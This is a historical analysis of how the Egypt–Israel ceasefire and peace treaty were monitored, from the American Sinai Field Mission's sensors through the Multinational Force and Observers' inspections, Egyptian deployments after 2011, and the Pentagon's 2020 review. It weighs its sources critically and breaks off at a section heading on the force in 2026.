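Besides objecting to the mission's old-fashioned equipment, Siilasvuo, the UN's chief coordinator, asked in his memoirs, which Vannoni quotes, why Israel could not simply trust the UN force, given its good experience with that force. The American mission, he wrote, "could only supplement Israel's own and the UNEF's early warning system." Vannoni calls Siilasvuo the commander of the UN force, but according to UN News (2003) he had left that post in 1975 and then coordinated UN peacekeeping from Jerusalem until 1979. As chairman of the Joint Commission, he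 was well placed to see what the mission reported, but he was also defending his own organisation.

Vannoni replies that the mission was meant to supplement them where warning mattered most. Siilasvuo also complained that it covered only a tiny part of the desert, and Vannoni answers that small places can decide the fate of whole regions, as the Strait of Tiran did in 1967. Vannoni worked at a Sandia centre that promotes this kind of monitoring, and his study recommends it for other regions, so he has an interest in the matter.

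Each has a point about area. An army would probably have needed the passes to keep its supplies moving, but there was also a road along the Mediterranean coast, which the Americans did not watch.

Vannoni's case is stronger on the speed and quality of reporting. The mission could get a report to both capitals within five minutes. Roberts recalled that when an aircraft crossed the buffer zone, the Swedish battalion might identify it as an Israeli fighter and the Indonesians as something else, while the Ghanaians might report a day later that they had seen nothing. The UN commander could not prefer one nation's account to another's without giving offence, so he sometimes needed two or three days to report. Roberts was criticising a rival organisation, and his own mission had trouble with aircraft too, but a report that arrived days later was no use as a warning.

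The two men come closest to agreement on deterrence. Time magazine observed when the mission began that its small American staff could scarcely halt an armoured column. Siilasvuo did not expect peacekeepers to do that, but he thought an attacker would have to either order them aside and lose surprise, or drive through them and face the world's condemnation. He added that this deterrent had failed in southern Lebanon in 1982, where the attacker did not care about world opinion. Although he thought the Sinai mission added little security, he conceded that the American presence had "a strong restrictive effect on attacks from either side." His claim is plausible, because an attack through the American positions would have put at risk American support that both governments badly wanted, but neither army ever tested it.

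So Siilasvuo was probably right that the sensors added little to what Israel could learn about Egyptian war preparations. But he seems to have undervalued the mission's other work, such as checking the surveillance stations and explaining unexpected gunfire, which did not depend on how much desert the mission covered.

### Monitoring and the will to peace

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, three years after the mission began. Vannoni concludes that the confidence created by UN and American monitoring contributed greatly to the treaty. GAO called the mission "an unqualified success", citing the respect it had earned from both sides and their request for civilian observers in the force that would follow.

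Leaders in both countries also praised the mission. Peres told Kontos that no other part of Sinai II had done as much to reduce tension. He said his colleagues had once seen him as the father of "a very unwelcome baby", but most of the critics had changed their minds. Fahmi, who had at first opposed an American presence, came to praise the mission, as did Gamasy. These compliments come from the mission's own official history, and the three men were speaking to the mission's director or his staff. Roberts, however, did not believe that the mission had earned either side's full trust after more than two years.

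Itshak Lederman, an Israeli lieutenant colonel, studied the Sinai agreements for his doctorate. In a 1989 paper that Vannoni quotes, he argued that the successful operation of the Sinai II monitoring "created the atmosphere and confidence needed" to complete the peace agreement. But he also wrote that such a system can succeed where the parties have the political will. This makes his first claim hard to prove, since governments with enough will to make the monitoring succeed might have made peace without it. Lederman was also writing about the whole system, including the UN force, the reconnaissance flights and the surveillance stations, so his argument does not show how much the American sensors contributed.

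The order of events suggests that political will came before the monitoring. Sadat had turned to Washington, reopened the canal and suggested American monitors before anyone had buried a sensor. The official history puts the two governments' determination to honour the agreement first among the reasons for its success. Confidence did not grow steadily afterwards. The *Jerusalem Post* was complaining that Israel was losing faith in Egypt's promises only two months before Sadat flew to Jerusalem, so it is hard to attribute his visit to trust built up by monitoring.

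Contact between the two armies followed a similar pattern. Their officers met in the Joint Commission throughout, but James Bahti, the mission's deputy director in 1978 and 1979, recalled that Egyptians and Israelis never came to dinner at the American camp at the same time until the last few months of his stay, when the treaty had brought them together. White saw one of those first meetings, where the Egyptians were stiff for about ten minutes before both sides began telling war stories.

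Still, political will might not have been enough on its own. Brian Mandell, a Canadian political scientist who published a study of the Sinai in 1988, argued that rivals who are ready for an agreement may lack the organisation and technical skill to verify it, and that outsiders can supply both. Vannoni summarises this argument and presents the Sinai as an example. Egypt and Israel, though, mainly needed someone whose word both would accept when a soldier saw lights in the desert or a bazooka under the breakfast pots. They had little need for Americans to teach them about sensors, because they already had capable armies and their own listening stations.

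Monitoring also mattered before it began, because Israel would not leave the passes without the American mission. Had Israel stayed, Sadat would have had much less to show for turning to Washington, and the later negotiations would have started from a worse position. Israel's condition is stronger evidence of the mission's importance than anything the mission detected. It suggests that the promise of monitoring helped the two governments act on a wish for peace they already had, and that the mission's daily work then kept small incidents from interfering.

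## From sensors to inspectors: the peace treaty and the multinational force, 1979 to 2010

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in Washington on 26 March 1979 that returned the Sinai to Egypt in two stages. The Israeli army would withdraw within nine months of ratification to a line from El Arish on the Mediterranean to Ras Mohammad at the peninsula's southern tip, and behind the international border by April 1982. The first stage would take it well east of the Giddi and Mitla passes, so nobody would need warning of an army entering them. Monitors would instead have to find out how many soldiers and weapons each side kept in each part of the Sinai.

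### The four zones

The treaty divided the Sinai into three zones and added a fourth, much narrower one on the Israeli side of the border. Vannoni gives the main limits:

| Zone | Location | Forces permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, from the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised division, with up to 22,000 troops, 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces and 126 anti-aircraft guns |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian battalions, with up to 4,000 troops, light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
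| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Peacekeepers, and Egyptian civil police |
| D | A strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 troops and no tanks or artillery |

Most of the limits fell on Egypt, which was also the country getting its land back. The limits restored the desert barrier that Israel had lost when it advanced to the canal in 1967. Egyptian tanks had to stay in the west, and to reach Israel they would have to cross two zones where even one tank was a violation.

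But Israel would have to watch for this from farther away. After the final withdrawal, Egypt could operate early warning stations and fly reconnaissance only in Zone A, and Israel only in Zone D. Israel therefore gave up the listening station at Giddi that it had insisted on keeping in 1975.

The treaty assigned the monitoring to the United Nations, on terms that show how much the 1967 withdrawal still mattered. Nelson (1980) explains in *Peacekeeping Aspects of the Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty* that both countries promised not to ask the UN force to leave. The UN could remove it only if the Security Council approved, with all five permanent members voting in favour. Any one of the five could thus keep the force in the Sinai, although none could contribute soldiers to it. But the Council also had to agree to provide the force, and any permanent member could veto that too.

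### How UNEF II ended

During the withdrawal, Egypt and Israel wanted UNEF II, the UN force already in the Sinai, to move east and occupy each area as the Israelis left. The United States argued that Waldheim, the Secretary-General, could order this himself, but he declined to act without the Security Council's consent. One senior UN official feared that the organisation would be "torn apart" if Waldheim acted without at least tacit Soviet agreement.

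The Soviet Union and most Arab governments opposed the treaty because it left the Palestinian question unsettled. Oleg Troyanovsky, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, said in April that extending the force's mandate would signify approval of the treaty. According to the United Nations, the Council had renewed that mandate eight times, most recently until 24 July 1979.

The Security Council never voted on extending the mandate. The United Nations yearbook for 1979 records that the mandate lapsed at midnight on 24 July, after Council members had agreed in consultations not to extend it. JTA's *UN Unit Lets Unef Mandate Expire* (1979) reports that they decided this in a closed, informal meeting lasting 45 minutes. Vannoni and The Press' *U.N. job over* (1980) are therefore wrong to say that the Soviet Union vetoed the extension. Its veto power still explains the outcome, since everyone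 expected the Soviet Union to use it if the question came to a vote.

Five days earlier, the two superpowers had agreed on a substitute. The UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), a group of unarmed military observers that had worked in the region since 1948, would send more observers and take over. Egypt accepted this, but Israel refused. Nelson lists its objections:

- The Secretary-General could withdraw the observers whenever he chose, as U Thant had withdrawn the first UNEF in 1967.
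- UNTSO had only about 120 to 130 officers in the Sinai, while UNEF II had more than 4,000 soldiers.
- Some UNTSO observers were Soviet officers.
- UNTSO existed to supervise a truce, and Egypt and Israel were now at peace.

The United States had an answer to most of these objections. The UN could enlarge UNTSO, the superpowers had agreed to keep their own officers out of the Sinai, and no Secretary-General had withdrawn the organisation in 31 years, even in 1967. An American official conceded that Washington could not veto a withdrawal, but Seymour Maxwell Finger, a former American representative on the UN's peacekeeping committee, disagreed in a letter to the *New York Times*. He pointed out that UNEF II had a fixed term and ended unless the Security Council renewed it, while UNTSO's mandate continued until the Council voted to end it, which the United States could veto.

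Finger had the better argument about the mandate, but it did not fully answer Israel's fear that a Secretary-General would act first and consult later. UNTSO observers took over the most essential posts on 1 August anyway, but Israel would not rely on them to police the treaty.

### The field mission's second job

Under the treaty, the Sinai Field Mission was to close once Israel had left the area of the passes. With UNEF II gone, Egypt and Israel asked the Americans to stay. On 5 September Sadat and Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, met in Haifa and agreed that their own soldiers would patrol the new buffer zone, just west of the line Israel was withdrawing to. Sadat had until then opposed stationing Israeli soldiers on Egyptian soil. Apparently in return, Begin promised to give back Mount Sinai two months early. Two weeks later, in Washington, Egypt, Israel and the United States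 agreed that the field mission would inspect the forces for both sides until April 1982.

Israel completed the first stage of its withdrawal on 23 January 1980, and two days later the mission stopped monitoring the passes. The mission's territory grew from 240 square miles to more than 15,600 (about 40,000 km²), or two-thirds of the Sinai, according to GAO. It leased three helicopters to cover it. Its staff shrank to 137 by February 1981, from about 175 at the height of its work at the passes.

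The mission could cover 65 times as much land with fewer people because it no longer tried to watch the land continuously. Vannoni describes four inspection teams, each with two American civilians and a liaison officer from the country under inspection. About twice a month, the mission spent two days photographing sites in the zones with hand-held cameras from low-flying light aircraft. The teams then inspected on the ground, taking two days for the installations in Zone A and one day each for Zones B and C, and counted the soldiers and weapons by hand.

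The mission also inspected four Israeli technical installations in the temporary buffer zone. The treaty called for random inspections there at least once a month, much like those the Americans had carried out at the surveillance stations. Israeli staff could have small arms for their own protection, but only officers could carry them outside the sites.

Sensors would have been little use for most of this work. At the passes, any unauthorised army truck was a violation, so detecting it was a large part of the job. In Zone A, Egypt was allowed up to 230 tanks. A roadside sensor might have shown that some of them were moving, but not whether the division had 230 or 250, so inspectors had to go to the garrisons and count them.

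A count shows only what is there on the day. The host country's officer travelled with the inspectors, so his army presumably knew when they were coming. The flights made it harder to move things beforehand, since the inspectors could compare the photographs with what they found on the ground. A garrison would have struggled to hide a brigade, though it might still have hidden a few weapons, as the Israelis had done at their surveillance station.

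In 27 months of inspections the mission cited 29 violations, all of them minor according to Vannoni. That is about one a month, compared with about two a month at the passes. The lower rate does not show that the two armies had become more careful, because an inspection every two weeks would miss a jeep that strayed over the line for ten minutes, which 24-hour surveillance of a short stretch of front line would catch. But inspectors would probably have seen a large breach of the limits, and the mission reported none.

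### The American guarantee

Egypt, Israel and the United States had expected trouble in the Security Council, so on the day of the signing President Carter sent nearly identical letters to Sadat and Begin. He promised that if the Council failed to provide the permanent force, the US president would take the steps needed to ensure "an acceptable alternative multinational force".

Israel tried to invoke this promise in July 1979, when UNEF II expired. JTA's *Moves at UN to Solve Issue of Peacekeeping Forces in Sinai* reports that Israel's UN ambassador, Yehuda Blum, called the American failure to form a force at such an early stage a cause for concern. Washington replied that the promise would apply only after the final withdrawal. Carter's wording supports Washington's position, since he was writing about the *permanent* stationing of UN personnel.

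Nelson also concluded that the letters were binding in international law. He relied on a 1974 case in which the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A state can bind itself by a declaration alone if it intends to, and the State Department had listed Carter's letters among American treaties in force. However, Carter had made the promise subject to American constitutional procedures, which in practice meant that Congress would have to approve the troops and the money.

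On 18 May 1981 the president of the Security Council announced that its members could not agree on a UN force. Egypt, Israel and the United States had been negotiating a substitute since March and had a draft by late June. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pact for Sinai peace force completed by 3 nations* (1981), the agreement would bring American troops into a Middle East peacekeeping operation for the first time. The final text, a Protocol to the peace treaty, created the Multinational Force and Observers. Egypt and Israel signed it in Washington on 3 August 1981.

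### The Protocol of August 1981

The MFO took over the functions that the treaty had given to the UN, but it depended on the consent of different governments. The Protocol text that the MFO publishes replaces the rule requiring Security Council approval for a withdrawal with the treaty's procedure for changing security arrangements. That procedure requires Egypt and Israel to agree, so neither could send the force home alone.

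The Protocol also has no expiry date, so the MFO would continue without any action by Egypt and Israel. UNEF II had ended because the Security Council took no action to extend it. GAO suggested that Congress might want a periodic review of the American role to make sure it was still needed. Some State Department officials objected that a time limit on American participation could make both countries doubt Washington's intentions. Congress still had to approve the American share of the budget every year, so the arrangement was not quite as permanent as the Protocol makes it look.

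Egypt and Israel jointly appoint a Director-General for a renewable four-year term, and they can replace him before it ends. He appoints the military commander, with their approval. The Director-General and the commander must have different nationalities. GAO reported an understanding that the Director-General would be an American and the commander would not. This gave political direction to an American without putting an American general in charge of troops in the Sinai.

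The two governments chose Leamon Hunt, a retired American diplomat, as the first Director-General, and he appointed Lieutenant General Fredrik Bull-Hansen of Norway as commander. Hunt worked at first from Alexandria, Virginia. He wanted a permanent headquarters near both countries but in neither, and in November 1982 he moved his staff to Rome at Italy's invitation. On 15 February 1984 gunmen killed him outside his home there. The MFO's own history, from 1999, attributes the murder to a unit of the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group.

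The Protocol provided for three infantry battalions totalling no more than 2,000 troops, plus observers and units for sea patrols, aircraft, supplies and communications. GAO put the whole force at about 2,500 people. Nearly half would be Americans: 808 infantry, 356 soldiers in a logistics unit and about 50 civilian observers. The troops would have machine guns and light mortars but no armoured vehicles or anti-tank weapons, so they, like the civilians at the passes, could not have stopped an army.

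GAO estimated the cost of starting the multinational force at $324 million through the end of 1983, more than three times what the field mission was expected to cost over its whole life. Construction contractors, including a large crew from Thailand, built the northern camp on an air base that the Israelis were still dismantling. E-Systems, which had operated the field mission's sensors, won the contract for food, laundry and maintenance.

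Under the Protocol, Egypt and Israel split equally any MFO costs that other sources do not cover. The United States became the main other source through letters exchanged with both governments on the same day. It paid 60 per cent of the costs in 1981 and 1982, when the MFO was building its camps. From 1983 the three countries each paid a third, which was about $35 million a year at first. The United States also spent about $8 million a year to continue its surveillance flights over the Sinai.

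Egypt and Israel therefore both chose and paid the people who inspected them. The MFO's *Origins* argues that paying gave both governments a "healthy sense of identification" with the force, but also obliged the negotiators to find ways to keep it objective. The main safeguard was that almost every decision needed both governments' consent. Egypt could not replace a Director-General who had embarrassed it unless Israel agreed, and Israel likewise needed Egypt's agreement. The rule would not have helped if both had wanted the MFO to overlook something, but then neither would have been deceived.

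### The dispute over European contingents

Finding other countries to join took longer. GAO reported that by September 1981 only Fiji, Colombia and Uruguay had formally offered troops. The United States also wanted Western European countries to take part, but Israel nearly rejected them.

Israel and the European countries that offered troops for the force quarrelled over the Palestinians. In June 1980, at Venice, the European Community had called for the Palestine Liberation Organization, which Israel regarded as a terrorist group, to be associated with the peace negotiations. When Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands offered contingents in November 1981, they made clear that they still held that position. Israel objected that the force existed to carry out the Egyptian–Israeli treaty, and that nobody should join it on the basis of another peace plan. Israel could refuse the contingents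 because the Protocol requires both parties to agree on the participating nations.

The American and Israeli governments resolved the dispute in December with a joint statement recording that the four countries had attached no political conditions to taking part. Israel accepted their participation early in 1982. The Europeans could hold to their views on the Palestinians as long as they kept those views separate from their work in the Sinai.

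The MFO's *Peacekeepers on the Ground* describes the support task that each of the four took on. Italy sent three coastal patrol vessels, France an air transport unit, the Netherlands military police and signallers, and Britain a headquarters unit. Australia and New Zealand together supplied a helicopter squadron. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchanges of Notes* (1982) shows that Britain's agreement took effect on 21 April 1982, only four days before the MFO began work.

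The infantry who manned the border posts came from Fiji, Colombia and the United States, and the civilian observers were all American. Under the Protocol, Egypt and Israel could each object to a contingent's nationality before its soldiers arrived. Israel had instead restricted the movements of UN soldiers after they arrived.

### How the MFO monitored the treaty

On 25 April 1982 Israel handed over the last of the Sinai except for Taba, a small border area on the Gulf of Aqaba that both countries claimed. The field mission closed the same day, and its members transferred to the MFO's Civilian Observer Unit. By 1999 the unit had only 15 members, about half of them on loan from the State Department. They were the only MFO personnel who regularly inspected all four zones.

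The observers followed much the same routine as before. They flew over the area, then spent two to four days visiting sites by helicopter and car with an Egyptian or Israeli liaison officer. In each full cycle they visited every military installation in the four zones. The Protocol requires inspections at least twice a month, and either country can ask for an extra one, which must take place within 48 hours. Each country also has its own surveillance, so if Israel saw something suspicious from the air, it could request an inspection without having to reveal how it knew.

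The Protocol calls these visits verifications, although in arms-control terms they were monitoring.

The MFO had to clear its inspection flights with the host country, and its aircraft could not cross the border without notifying both governments and getting their permission. These procedures suited a treaty between two sovereign states at peace, but they gave garrisons some notice of an inspection. With that notice, the limits on large units were easier to check than the limits on small weapons.

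The three battalions operated observation posts, checkpoints and patrols in Zone C, where only the MFO was supposed to have soldiers. The Fijians covered the north, the Colombians the centre and the Americans the south. In June 1998 they had 30 remote sites, most of them isolated, which got all their water, food and fuel by road from the two main camps. Soldiers at the checkpoints recorded what entered the zone on its paved roads. The Italian vessels patrolled the Strait of Tiran, whose closure had helped start the 1967 war.

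When someone found a possible violation, the commander referred it to the Director-General, who decided whether it was real. If it was, the commander reported it to both countries at the same time, within 24 hours of the MFO confirming it. The country at fault had 48 hours to correct it. This was much slower than the field mission's alerts from the passes, but a violation such as a battalion having too many vehicles was seldom an emergency.

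The outsider's role had also grown, because the MFO's Director-General, unlike the Joint Commission under Sinai II, could formally determine that a violation had occurred. He could not punish anyone, though. The MFO acknowledges that some violations ended only after a period of discussion, which suggests that the 48-hour limit was not always met.

Most of that discussion took place through the liaison system, which replaced the Joint Commission after the withdrawal. Egypt and Israel each appointed a senior officer to run it, and a direct telephone line connected their offices. The two sides had to meet at least once a month, alternately in El Arish and Beersheba, and within 24 hours if either side or the MFO's commander asked. MFO officers also met their Egyptian and Israeli counterparts every day. Vannoni reports that officers settled most disputes in the field or in a committee of generals,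 and sent the rest to ministers.

In its history, the MFO says that both countries broke the rules at times and that its neutrality has "never been in doubt". It gives no totals, so nobody can compare its record with the field mission's 90 violations or the later 29. This is partly by design, because the Protocol obliges members to use "the utmost discretion", even after they leave, and the MFO reports its findings to the two governments and not to the public. Discretion probably made it easier for an army to admit a mistake, but it also means that outsiders have to judge the force mainly by the continued peace and both governments' continued funding.

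Egypt and Israel also asked the MFO to run an observation post at Taba while arbitrators considered their dispute over the area. The MFO ran the post from January 1987 until Egypt recovered Taba in March 1989. In September 2005, as Israel left the Gaza Strip, the two countries agreed that Egypt could post border guards along its 14 km frontier with Gaza, in Zone C, where the treaty had allowed Egypt only police. The guards could deal only with smuggling, infiltration and terrorism, and the MFO checked that they kept to the terms. The two countries agreed to much larger changes after 2011.

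### Inspectors instead of sensors

In 1998, Vannoni described the MFO's soldiers watching from manned posts with optical devices. They had no network of buried detectors like the one at the passes. A lack of equipment does not explain this, since GAO had noted in 1981 that the field mission had electronic instruments the new force might be able to use.

Part of the explanation is the counting problem the mission had faced in 1980. Zone C was a better place for sensors, because any army column there would have been a violation. But civilians also used its roads, and tourism and farming were bringing more civilians. Even at the passes, the Americans had needed people to identify what the sensors detected.

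The two sides also no longer needed such a fast alarm. After 1982 Egypt's tanks were on the far side of the Sinai, and Israel could use its own surveillance to watch for signs of an attack.

The treaty specified checkpoints, patrols and observation posts. The MFO needed both countries' consent to change its main elements or where it stationed them, so replacing soldiers with machines was as much a political decision as a technical one. Egypt and Israel agreed to some cuts. The number of troops fell from 2,692 in 1983 to 1,896 in 1998, and the annual budget fell from $73.7 million in 1988 to $51 million in 1995. The savings came from closing or moving posts and running the force more cheaply.

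Vannoni concluded that neither ground sensors nor aircraft could probably do the whole job without some people on the ground. His conclusion carries weight because he had an interest in promoting monitoring technology. But he was arguing for a mixture of people and machines, and the MFO could surely have used more machines than it did, such as cameras to watch checkpoint roads.

In 2002 the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, called for cutting the American contingent in the Sinai from 865 troops to 26, according to Crawford and Bonin (2006) in *Cooperative Border Monitoring*, a presentation from Sandia, Vannoni's laboratory. The work had also become more dangerous. In August 2005 a bomb went off outside the northern camp, in the first attack aimed at the force in the Sinai. Crawford and Bonin proposed giving the MFO sensors so that it could manage with fewer people. They suggested starting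 with a site survey and a study of the options, and inviting Egyptian, Israeli and MFO experts to Sandia.

Egypt and Israel wanted the Americans to stay. *Avoiding an Epic Mistake* (Orion and Thompson, 2020) describes Pentagon reviews of the American role in the 1990s, in 2002 and in 2007. Most ended in some reduction, but both countries opposed a full withdrawal each time. Thompson had commanded the MFO and was arguing for keeping American troops in it, so he was not a neutral judge of their value. The two governments' objections are better evidence, because neither had to defend a force that cost it millions of dollars a year and inspected its army twice a month.

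Orion and Thompson also call the American troops a "tripwire", because an attack through the Sinai would immediately involve the United States. They think that without the troops, an Egyptian leader would face stronger pressure to move more forces into the peninsula, and Israel would feel obliged to respond. Sensors could have taken over some of the watching, but they could not have involved the United States in this way. In 2005, three years after Rumsfeld had asked to cut the American contingent to 26, it still had 687 soldiers.

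## The multinational force under strain, 2011 to December 2026

President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt fell from power in February 2011, and an armed insurgency spread through the northern Sinai. For almost 30 years the MFO had checked that Egypt kept few soldiers in the central Sinai and only border guards and police in the east. Egypt now wanted a large army in both areas to fight the insurgents. Israel, which the limits were mainly meant to protect, also wanted the insurgents defeated.

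### Egyptian troops above the treaty limits

The treaty allowed the two countries to change its security arrangements if both agreed. They had already agreed in 2005 to let Egypt post border guards beside Gaza. Eleiba (2021), in *Egypt-Israel*, puts that force at 750 men, with 250 on active duty at any time, 250 in camp and 250 on leave.

The next increases followed two attacks. In August 2011 militants from the Sinai attacked Israel, and people died on both sides of the border. A month later a mob stormed the Israeli embassy in Cairo, and Egyptian forces had to get the staff out. In August 2012 militants killed 16 Egyptian border guards, took their armoured vehicle and drove it through the border before Israeli tanks and aircraft stopped them. Egypt's new president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, replaced his defence chiefs. The new defence minister, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, then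 sent the army into the northern Sinai without coordinating with Israel.

Israel already knew about this deployment, so reporting it could not settle the matter. Israel needed to know what the troops were for, and whether a government run by the Muslim Brotherhood still meant to keep the treaty. According to Orion and Thompson, the MFO's Director-General, David Satterfield, travelled between Cairo, the Sinai, Jerusalem and Tel Aviv, carrying messages and working out procedures for the new situation. They credit the MFO with helping to contain the crisis. That is plausible, but Israel also had a strong reason to be patient, because the militants Egypt was now fighting had just driven into Israeli territory.

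After that, Israel readily agreed to larger Egyptian deployments. In February 2018 Egypt's chief of staff said that 88 battalions were fighting terrorism across the Sinai. The treaty allows 34: 30 army battalions in the west and four border guard battalions in the centre. Egypt also brought in tanks and combat aircraft with Israel's approval (Aronson 2020, *Whither the MFO?*). According to a *New York Times* report that Orion and Thompson cite, Israel joined the campaign by carrying out air strikes in Egypt with Cairo's consent.

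The figure of 88 does not show whether Egypt kept the agreement, because Israel had approved extra forces. Finding out would require comparing the battalions on the ground with the ones Israel had approved, and that comparison was now the MFO's job.

### Checking an exception

Aronson, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, doubted that this left the MFO with a real job. He argued that Egypt and Israel had "agreed to ignore" the treaty's prohibitions rather than change them, and he asked how anyone could monitor compliance with a treaty that both parties had agreed to violate.

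"Violate" is too strong, because the treaty lets the two countries change its security arrangements by agreement. Orion and Thompson also describe the MFO's job as one that still made sense, since it monitored what Egypt had actually deployed and checked it against what the two sides had agreed. They think Israel's continuing consent owed much to those checks.

Suppose that Israel approves ten extra battalions in the central zone, where the treaty allows four. The inspectors then compare their count with a limit of 14. If they find 16, Egypt has exceeded the limit by two, and Israel learns this from the inspectors rather than from Egypt.

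An exception can make monitoring both harder and more useful. When the treaty allowed no tanks in the central Sinai, one photograph of a tank was enough to prove a violation. Once Israel had approved some tanks, somebody had to count the tanks and know which ones it had approved. Israel could do part of this with its own surveillance, but it could not send inspectors into Egyptian garrisons.

However, inspectors could not judge whether Israel was wise to keep agreeing. Orion and Thompson, who strongly support the MFO, say the limits were eroding and the Sinai was gradually being remilitarised, whatever the purpose. Some Israeli analysts were already warning that Egypt's new military infrastructure could support a campaign much larger than counterterrorism. Barracks and depots built to fight insurgents would remain after the insurgents had gone. This worry was about the agreed numbers themselves,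 so an accurate report that Egypt was within them would not have answered it.

Egypt announced on 8 November 2021 that a joint Egyptian-Israeli military committee had amended the security agreement to allow more border guards, with better equipment, around Rafah on the Gaza border. Israel had previously limited the guards there to personal weapons, according to Eleiba. The Defense Post reported that this was the first agreed increase since 2018 and that Egypt did not say how many soldiers it would send.

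Eleiba, writing in the state-owned Egyptian weekly *Al-Ahram*, calls this the first amendment to the treaty in four decades. But *Major General Evan Williams, ONZM*, the Governor-General of New Zealand's honours citation for the officer who commanded the MFO at the time, refers to a third amendment. The citation may be counting earlier arrangements, such as the 2005 one, that Eleiba treats as separate from the treaty. If people this close to the agreement count its amendments differently, the line between a temporary permission and a change to the treaty cannot have been very clear.

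The citation also credits Williams with helping to create the conditions for the compromise. The MFO thus helped the parties agree on a new rule and then checked that they kept it. This gave the MFO some stake in the rule's success, but it would have struggled to hide any bias from two governments that also watched each other.

### Attacks on the force and the move to cameras

The MFO had built its northern camp at el-Gorah, in the part of the Sinai where the insurgency was now strongest. Wikiwand's *Multinational Force and Observers*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes the camp as under threat of attack by the local branch of Islamic State from 2012 to 2016. The camp also ran short of water and fuel, and the Egyptian military operations that the MFO was supposed to monitor cut off nearly all its telephone and internet connections for long periods.

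The small remote posts it supplied by road were even more exposed. A roadside bomb wounded six peacekeepers, four of them American. On 31 October 2015 a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai, and Islamic State claimed responsibility.

Later, the Pentagon formally told Egypt and Israel that it was reviewing the force. According to a Reuters story in The Jordan Times, *US reviewing Sinai peacekeeper mission, looks at automating jobs*, American officials thought remote surveillance might eventually let them withdraw hundreds of their roughly 700 troops. The Pentagon's spokesman, Captain Jeff Davis, did not think anyone was discussing a complete withdrawal. He said the mission had stayed largely the same for 30 years, and that the review would look for functions "that can be automated or done through remote monitoring."

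Crawford and Bonin had proposed much the same thing at Sandia ten years earlier. The idea had improved little since, but leaving soldiers at isolated posts had become more dangerous.

The MFO had already abandoned or handed over ten observation posts between 2013 and 2016 because of the danger, according to a 2018 US Army study quoted by Aronson. It moved its headquarters and all non-essential staff from the northern camp to the southern one, at Sharm el-Sheikh on the Red Sea, about as far from the insurgency as possible within the peninsula. It also began replacing observers with camera sites, slowly at first and then quickly in 2016. The authorised strength of the American contingent fell to 454 that year.

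In 1998 the MFO had 30 remote sites. By 2020 it had six manned remote sites and six camera checkpoints in the eastern Sinai. The cameras took over only the work of watching from fixed posts, which had needed the most soldiers and supply convoys. Civilian observers still carried out the inspections, and other troops still patrolled by land and sea.

This was a sensible division of work. A camera can record an armoured column on a road without putting anyone at risk, but it cannot show whether the column belongs to a battalion that Israel has approved, or what is inside a garrison.

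But the MFO seems to have chosen what to automate more for safety than because it had found that cameras watched better. If most of the ten lost posts were in the north, as seems likely, the MFO gave up some of its observers where Egypt was sending the most troops. Orion and Thompson see the redeployment as a success and contrast it with the UN force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, which they say essentially collapsed in the same years. Thompson commanded the MFO from 2014 to 2017, so he is defending his own decisions, but the MFO did stay in the Sinai and keep both governments' support.

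It is less clear whether automation saved money. Aronson says technical monitoring was more expensive, while Orion and Thompson call the new arrangement more efficient, but neither source gives figures. The smaller force did free a few hundred American soldiers, as the Pentagon had wanted.

### The Pentagon's 2020 review

In February 2020 the Pentagon was looking for missions to cut so it could concentrate on China and Russia. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had served in the MFO. He asked a congressional committee whether the Sinai was still a valid mission for American forces, and said that if it was not, "then we delete it." The Army began planning serious cuts that year and a complete withdrawal by the end of 2021.

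People who knew of the plan told Orion and Thompson that the Pentagon argued that Egypt and Israel got on well enough to do without an intermediary, that other countries would replace the American troops, and that those troops would be more useful elsewhere. Aronson added that the MFO was trying to monitor a battlefield, and that the weapons Egypt had brought in with Israel's agreement had gone beyond the old limits.

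He also thought that an understanding between Israel, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had secured the MFO's remaining task, keeping the Strait of Tiran open to shipping. In a deal over the island of Tiran, Saudi Arabia had agreed to honour Egypt's commitments there. But the Saudi foreign minister said those commitments included "the stationing of an international force on the islands", so Saudi Arabia was accepting the monitors of a peace treaty it had not signed. In 2020 a small MFO contingent was still on Tiran. The understanding therefore seems to be a reason to keep the force.

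Orion and Thompson's best argument against an American withdrawal is that the Pentagon would have gained only 452 soldiers, about 0.05 per cent of the Army, while the MFO would have lost its eight American Black Hawk helicopters. The MFO needed them for inspections and for evacuating casualties, and no other acceptable country could replace them. This rebuts the claim that other countries would fill the gap, at least for the helicopters, and it would hold even if Egypt and Israel trusted each other completely. Orion and Thompson also expected the remaining contingents to leave soon after the Americans.

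They also feared that, without the American tripwire, an Egyptian build-up and an Israeli response would lead to further escalation, although neither government wanted a war. Egypt might take the response as a threat and fly fighters over the Sinai without coordination, or move air defences east of the canal. Nobody can test this, but the uncoordinated deployment of August 2012 shows that an Egyptian build-up was possible.

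Their reply to the claim that relations had matured is weaker: they argue that good relations prove how essential the peacekeepers have been. Bad relations could presumably be cited as proof too, so this argument would justify keeping the force whatever happened. In 2020 a shared enemy in the Sinai explained much of the cooperation, and Sisi, now president, had close dealings with Israel that most of his army did not know about. But if cooperation depended on a few officers and a common enemy, that was a reason to be careful about removing the monitors.

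Egypt and Israel again wanted the Americans to stay. Aronson, who thought the MFO's best days were over, accepted that both countries valued its American troops as a sign of American power and commitment, "symbolically if not materially". In May a bipartisan group in Congress wrote to the administration in support of the MFO.

The withdrawal did not happen. *Sinai mission bolsters National Guard readiness, interoperability* (Greenhill, 2021) reports that a Texas National Guard artillery regiment was serving in the Sinai in June 2021, and that troops from Pennsylvania were due to relieve it later that year. The wishes of Egypt, Israel and Congress probably mattered more than any judgment of how well the cameras and patrols were monitoring the zones, because the arguments for and against withdrawal had mostly been about other things.

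### The force in 2026

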